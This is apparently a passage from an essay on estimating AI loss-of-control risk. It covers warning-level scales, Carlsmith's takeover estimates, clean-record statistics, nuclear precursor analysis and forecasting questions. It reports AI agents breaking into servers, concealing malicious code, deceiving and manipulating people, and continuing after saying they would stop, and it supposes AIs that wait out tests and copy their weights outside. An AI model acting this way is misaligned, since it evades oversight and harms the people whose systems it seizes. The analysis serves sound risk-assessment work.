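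These figures assume that the system judges each test independently. If it recognises something common to all 20, it will pass all of them, and the last 19 tests add nothing. Testers should vary their bait widely. They can easily fake a stray password, but it would be very hard to fake a chance to take permanent control of a company or a government, which may be the only chance the system is waiting for.

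An AI system that intends to wait may also be caught through its mistakes. AI systems can be excellent at one skill and poor at another, so it may misjudge its chances. It might write flawless malicious code but fail to realise that somebody is watching the network. The agents at Hugging Face worked together for days under the false belief that a scorer was reading their transcripts. That is some reason to expect errors from patient systems too, though fewer as they improve. If one acts too early, its failure deserves far more attention than an ordinary sandbox escape, because it would be evidence about systems that don't show up in ordinary records.

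### Grading the warnings

Since no single event settles how dangerous AI systems are, some analysts prefer a scale that rises as evidence accumulates. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts one from intelligence agencies, which track signs of a coming attack. The paper distinguishes indicators, which are kinds of behaviour that would be worrying, from indications, which are documented cases of such behaviour.

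Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Several cover efforts as well as results. For example, unauthorised acquisition of resources includes "autonomous efforts" to obtain them, so a failed attempt can count as an indication. The levels are as follows.

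| Level | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across different uses, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
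| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

Measurable harm doesn't appear until Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by then such systems may already be in use at scale, and that people may have too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. This is a good reason to let failed attempts raise the level early.

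On 6 August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, where all three work, considered the attack on Hugging Face, the Claude break-ins known by then, and AISI's case together, and placed them at Level 2. It reasoned that the incidents had moved beyond test environments and that all involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. It also found that in all of them developers or testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

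That rating seems too low by the institute's own scale. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, which is enough for Level 3. It found deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources in AISI's case, which it called the most concerning. Three indicators in a single case is one of the signs listed at Level 4, but the scale doesn't state whether a case needs every listed sign or just one. AISI's agent also concealed its code but caused no known harm. Level 3 would have been easier to defend, and the institute could reasonably have added that the missing safeguards made the incidents less representative of ordinary use.

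One number has to cover where an event happened, how many worrying behaviours it involved and how much damage it did, which is part of the trouble. Separate grades for disposition, capability and safeguards would be more useful to whoever has to respond. AISI's case would rate high for disposition, moderate for capability and high for weakness of safeguards, at least in that test. The grades would still be provisional, since RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which warning signs are best.

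Low levels need the most careful interpretation. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. Level 0 means that nobody has *observed* an indication, which would also be true if an AI were waiting to act. Anyone who reports Level 0 should also report how many opportunities the AI had, how tempting they were and how often it seemed to suspect a test.

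## Estimating the probability of a successful power grab

People who see failed attempts as warnings often want to use them to estimate the probability of a successful power grab. A security team may need the probability that an agent takes over a server this year, and a government may want the probability that AI systems take over far more than a server. The definition of an attempt changes the intermediate numbers in such an estimate, but it shouldn't change the final probability.

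### One probability in two parts

If an AI can't succeed without trying, then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times and the agent takes over a server in 4 of the runs. On a narrow definition, an attempt begins when the agent tries to log in, which it does in 20 runs. The probability of an attempt is then 2 percent and 20 percent of attempts succeed, so the probability of a successful takeover is 0.4 percent. On a wider definition, an attempt begins when the agent probes the server's defences, which it does in 80 runs. The probability of an attempt is then 8 percent and 5 percent of attempts succeed, so the probability of a successful takeover is still 0.4 percent.

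Taking the two factors from different sources can lead to mistakes. A newspaper might report that the agent makes attempts in 8 percent of runs, while the security team reports that 20 percent of attempts succeed. Multiplying these gives 1.6 percent, four times the true rate. Checking each figure separately wouldn't reveal the error, because both are accurate.

The formula also fails if the definition of an attempt leaves out some of the successes. Suppose that in one of the 4 successful runs the agent never tried to log in, and instead talked an administrator into giving it control. If the narrow definition still finds 20 attempts, only 3 of them succeeded, and the product falls to 0.3 percent. Anyone who wants the probability that an AI *gains* power, however it does so, has to add another term:

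P(gain) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(gain given no attempt)

The added term isn't always small. People may hand power to an AI system that never sought it. Some of the Claude models that broke into real companies also arguably gained unauthorized access without attempting to, because they thought the exercise allowed it.

Some disputes about AI takeover concern only one of the factors. Thorstad thinks other writers move too quickly from the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. If he is right, a catastrophic attempt is less likely than they believe, but the chance that such an attempt would succeed is unchanged. Part of his evidence is that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is only modest evidence of how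 a model would act, since Anthropic's research model often said it would stop and then carried on.

Carlsmith lists things an AI might need to gain power, such as secrecy, computing power, money and human labour, and argues that going from seeking power to getting it is far from trivial. How much hacking skill helps, for example, depends on the defences of the time. He also notes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. The probability of an attempt and the probability that it succeeds are therefore linked. A more capable AI may try less often but succeed more often when it does, so a success rate measured on clumsy agents can't be applied to careful ones.

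### Carlsmith's six estimates

Carlsmith gave each premise of his argument a probability, on the assumption that the earlier premises were true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build such systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
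| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways | 65% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 percent, which he rounds to 5 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by systems built out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without changing his probabilities for the six premises. He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

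Premise four roughly covers attempts to gain power, and premise five covers their success, but premise four only counts attempts that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. Suppose that including failed attempts of any size raises premise four's probability from 65 to 90 percent. The extra 25 points come from futures in which AI systems try to gain power but cause less than a trillion dollars of damage. Barring a takeover that causes very little damage, humanity keeps control in those futures, so they add nothing to the probability of disempowerment. Premise five's probability must therefore fall to 0.26 ÷ 0.90, or about 29 percent.

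Carlsmith chose 40 percent for premise five on the assumption that the world had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage and, in his words, "things are looking dire". That figure makes no sense for a world in which the worst event so far is malicious code that a maintainer rejected. Keeping it would raise the overall estimate from 5.1 to 7.1 percent without any new evidence about AI. The mistake is easy to make because the 40 percent is already published, while the new figure has to be worked out.

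Someone could instead keep premise four's wording and add a premise about attempts before it, but premise four's probability would then have to be conditional on an attempt. If attempts have a probability of 90 percent, the probability of high-impact power-seeking *given* an attempt must be 0.65 ÷ 0.90, or 72 percent. Leaving it at 65 percent would cut the overall estimate to 4.6 percent. Carlsmith warns of a related bias in which people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. He offers versions of the argument with fewer premises partly for this reason.

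The failed attempts of 2026 could justify changing the estimate for premise four as Carlsmith worded it, because they show that AI agents will sometimes go after access nobody gave them. That makes high-impact power-seeking more likely. But one of his main reasons for doubting the premise was that he expected a good number of warning shots first, and people might respond to them. A failed attempt should therefore raise the estimate if developers ignore it, and might lower it if they fix the cause.

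### What a clean record can show

Carlsmith's figures are judgements. A developer with a record of many runs can do some statistics instead, even if no agent has ever succeeded. Let *p* be the probability of success in each run. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

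For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a success, the bound is about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 runs would be less than 5 percent.

Even after 1,000 clean tests, a developer's agent could have a success rate of 0.3 percent without the developer having been especially lucky. If the agent runs a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 successful power grabs a day. The developer would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

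Suppose that the 1,000 runs included 20 failed attempts, as in the earlier example of an agent that tried to take over a server. With no successes in 20 attempts, the equation gives an upper bound of about 14 percent per attempt. Multiplying this by the 2 percent attempt rate gives 0.28 percent per run, which is slightly lower than the previous bound only because the calculation treats the attempt rate as exactly 2 percent. The developer therefore learns almost nothing new about the risk under the conditions it tested by separating attempts from successes.

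Separating the attempt rate from the success rate of attempts helps when conditions change. Suppose the developer moves the agent to a company with poor security, where half of all attempts would succeed. If the agent still makes attempts in 2 percent of runs, it will succeed in 1 percent of runs, or about 10 in every 1,000. That is more than three times the bound from the tests. If the developer had recorded only "0 successes in 1,000 runs", it could not have calculated this and might have expected the same result at the new company.

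### Three ways the calculation goes wrong

The rule of three assumes independent runs, a stable rate, and a complete record, and each of these assumptions is doubtful for AI agents.

Runs aren't independent if agents can help each other or share the same blind spot. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't count as 700 separate trials. Suppose a developer's 1,000 runs consist of 10 groups of 100 agents, and the agents in each group succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent per group. Even if copies of one model on identical servers don't communicate, their outcomes could be almost as closely correlated, because a trick that works for one would probably work for the rest.

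The rate isn't stable if developers replace the model, defenders repair their systems, or the agent gets better at choosing its moment. A clean record from last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's. The problem is most extreme with an AI that is waiting for a good chance, because the formula would give a lower probability after each uneventful run.

If the events missing from the record are all failures, the overall bound on the probability of a successful takeover barely changes. Suppose the agent made 40 attempts, all of which failed, and investigators found only 20. The true attempt rate is 4 percent, twice what they reported, but the bound on success per attempt is about 7 percent, half of what they reported, so the product is still about 0.3 percent. Missing successes would raise the overall bound. If investigators would notice only half of all successful takeovers,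 it doubles to 0.6 percent. The intrusion that OpenAI's staff noticed only after a server crash shows that investigators can miss successes. A developer that wants to rely on a clean record should first plant some fake successes and see how many its investigators find.

### Weighting attempts by how close they came

The calculations above treat every failed attempt alike. An agent that guesses one password and gives up counts the same as an agent stopped only by one alert student. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, because reactor cores are damaged so rarely that regulators can learn little from accidents alone about how likely the next one is.

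The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the country's civil nuclear plants. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC started its accident precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under the programme, the NRC estimates the probability that each event would have led to reactor core damage.

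Analysts get this probability from an event tree. The tree starts with something going wrong, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, and branches at each safety system depending on whether the system works or fails. Every path ends in either a safe shutdown or a damaged core. Analysts mark the systems that actually failed as failed and use the usual failure probabilities for the rest. Even if the emergency generators started, for example, analysts still include the usual probability that they don't start.

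The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets thresholds for the probability of core damage. An event normally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, as an important precursor at one in 10,000, and as a significant one at one in 1,000. If equipment is out of order but nothing else has gone wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A broken generator can therefore count as a precursor even if it was never needed.

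The list of significant precursors in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) includes a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Operators cooled the reactor by other means. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 40 percent, the highest on the list. A record of only actual core damage would omit the fire. The list excludes Three Mile Island because the core there was damaged.

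Weighting incidents by risk can give a very different result from counting them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

The same method would be useful for AI. Suppose one agent makes 20 failed attempts to take over a server. Eighteen had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, one had a 10 percent chance, and one had a 40 percent chance. These add up to about 0.52 expected successes, so an agent making the same series of attempts repeatedly would succeed on average about once every two series. A second agent makes 40 failed attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, for a total of 0.04. Although the second agent made twice as many attempts, the first agent's expected number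 of successes was about 13 times higher.

### Why there are no event trees for AI

The probabilities are hard to find. Suppose the malicious code that AISI's agent submitted on GitHub could have infected users only if no outsider noticed it, the maintainer accepted it, and nobody removed it before people installed it. If the chances of these three things were 30, 50 and 40 percent, the attempt would have had a 6 percent chance of success. But those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If each could be anywhere from half to double the number used here, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.75 to 48 percent.

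Multiplying the three also assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. If the code was hidden well enough to fool one reader, it would be more likely to fool the next. Nuclear analysts have to deal with linked failures too, but an agent, unlike a generator, can look for the one trick that gets past every safeguard. This may be why the NRC leaves security-related reports out of its precursor programme.

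Analysts would also have to agree on which bad outcome they are estimating the probability of. Nuclear engineers use core damage. For AI power grabs, the estimate depends heavily on the outcome chosen. For example, AISI's agent had almost no chance of reaching its own target through the project, but a much higher chance of harming the project's users. Its chance of achieving a global takeover would be close to zero.

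The NRC has decades of experience, but its models still have gaps. It finished adding earthquakes to its models of all plants only in 2017, and most of the models still don't include fires inside the plant. Analysts fill these gaps with judgement. AI models and the software around them change within months, and nobody has a list of the ways an agent might gain power that is nearly as complete as the NRC's models.

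Developers could still build event trees for a few well-defined outcomes, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. They know which safeguards the model would have to get past, and they could measure how often each one fails by testing the safeguards separately and then together. For other outcomes, a rough scale is better than a numerical probability, which would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. An investigator could record how many safeguards were left when the attempt failed, and whether the last one was a technical barrier or a person who happened to be paying attention. A developer could then limit how many of the closest calls it will accept, much as the NRC once had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

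### The takeover that nobody could record

If an AI takeover killed everyone, no one would be left to record it. If it left people alive but powerless, there might be witnesses, but the AI would probably control what they could publish. An independent historian could therefore only ever read a history with no total takeovers. Is such a history still useful evidence of how likely a takeover is?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom raised this problem in 2010 for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They called the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow", and argued that ignoring them leads people to underestimate the risk. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, they concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

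In their main example, a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening in each period, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Most histories with many disasters end in extinction. Survivors will typically have had a disaster in only about one period in 11 (0.05 ÷ 0.55). The true rate is 5.5 times the rate in their records, so survivors who trust their records seem bound to be too optimistic.

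Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival. Survival would be very unlikely if disasters were common, so it is a reason to think that they are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel out, and that the recorded rate is therefore a good guide.

For example, suppose life has survived 22 periods with two disasters, and the survivors want to know whether disasters happen in half of all periods or in one in 11. Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. *Given* survival, a record of two disasters favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, they favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. Getting two heads in 22 coin tosses would favour a one in 11 chance of heads over a one in two chance by exactly the same odds.

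Thomas compares the mistake to a misuse of survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher looked only for people who were still alive. But if the researcher had picked the ten when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whatever happened to it. The Martian should conclude from our survival that disasters are rare. We know everything relevant that the Martian knows, so we should conclude the same.

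Thomas's argument is open to dispute because it depends on how people should reason about their own existence when the number of people who ever live depends on the risk they are estimating. He expects disagreement about this. The online post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the effect, but its author claims to be extremely uncertain. Still, Thomas seems to have the better case, because the record we have can be more probable on some hypotheses than on others even if we couldn't have seen a different one.

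For AI, it makes little difference who is right. Suppose capable agents have existed for three years. Even if Thomas is right and each year counts in full, three years without a takeover only lower the 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability of takeover to 63 percent. The agents of those years were also far less able to take over than later ones may be, so the record would be a poor guide to the future even if it had been kept by observers who would survive a takeover. Smaller power grabs are much better evidence because they leave people and their records intact, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect them.

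### What a forecasting question counts

Forecasting websites and surveys offer another source of probabilities. Each question has resolution rules, which determine what has to happen for the answer to be yes. Carlsmith admits that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market, and making them precise would mean choosing a stage to count. Consider three invented questions about the years before 2031:

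- **Attempt:** Will a developer report that one of its models tried, without instructions, to copy its own weights to an outside server?
- **Escape:** Will a model run on outside computers for at least seven days against its developer's wishes?
- **Takeover:** Will AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity?

| What happens | Attempt | Escape | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocks the copying, and the developer reports it | Yes | No | No |
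| A safeguard blocks the copying, and the developer keeps quiet | No | No | No |
| The copy runs outside for two days, and the developer reports it | Yes | No | No |
| The copy runs outside for a month, and only journalists reveal it | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems take permanent control of the world | Depends on earlier reports | Depends on how they did it | Yes, if anyone can still settle the question |

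The answer to the attempt question depends partly on how candid developers are. A forecaster who thinks an attempt is 80 percent likely, and that developers would report it half the time, should answer 40 percent. If developers became more secretive, the forecast would fall even if the models were no safer.

Dividing the escape forecast by the attempt forecast gives the probability that an attempt succeeds only if every event that counts as an escape also counts as an attempt. The month-long escape in the table counts for one question and not the other, so the division doesn't give that probability. For example, if forecasters give 40 percent for the attempt question and 5 percent for the escape question, we can't conclude that an attempt has a 12.5 percent chance of succeeding.

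Forecasting contests can reward people for understating the probability of an AI takeover. Many contests penalise forecasters by the square of their error. If a forecaster believes a takeover has a 5 percent chance and says so, the penalty is 0.0025 if no takeover happens, while an answer of zero would receive no penalty. If a takeover does happen, no one will score the forecasts. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore answer zero whatever they believe, so a low forecast is weak evidence that forecasters think the risk is low.

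A question about Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage would largely avoid this problem, because people would probably still be around to answer it. It would also count a failed takeover that caused that much damage.
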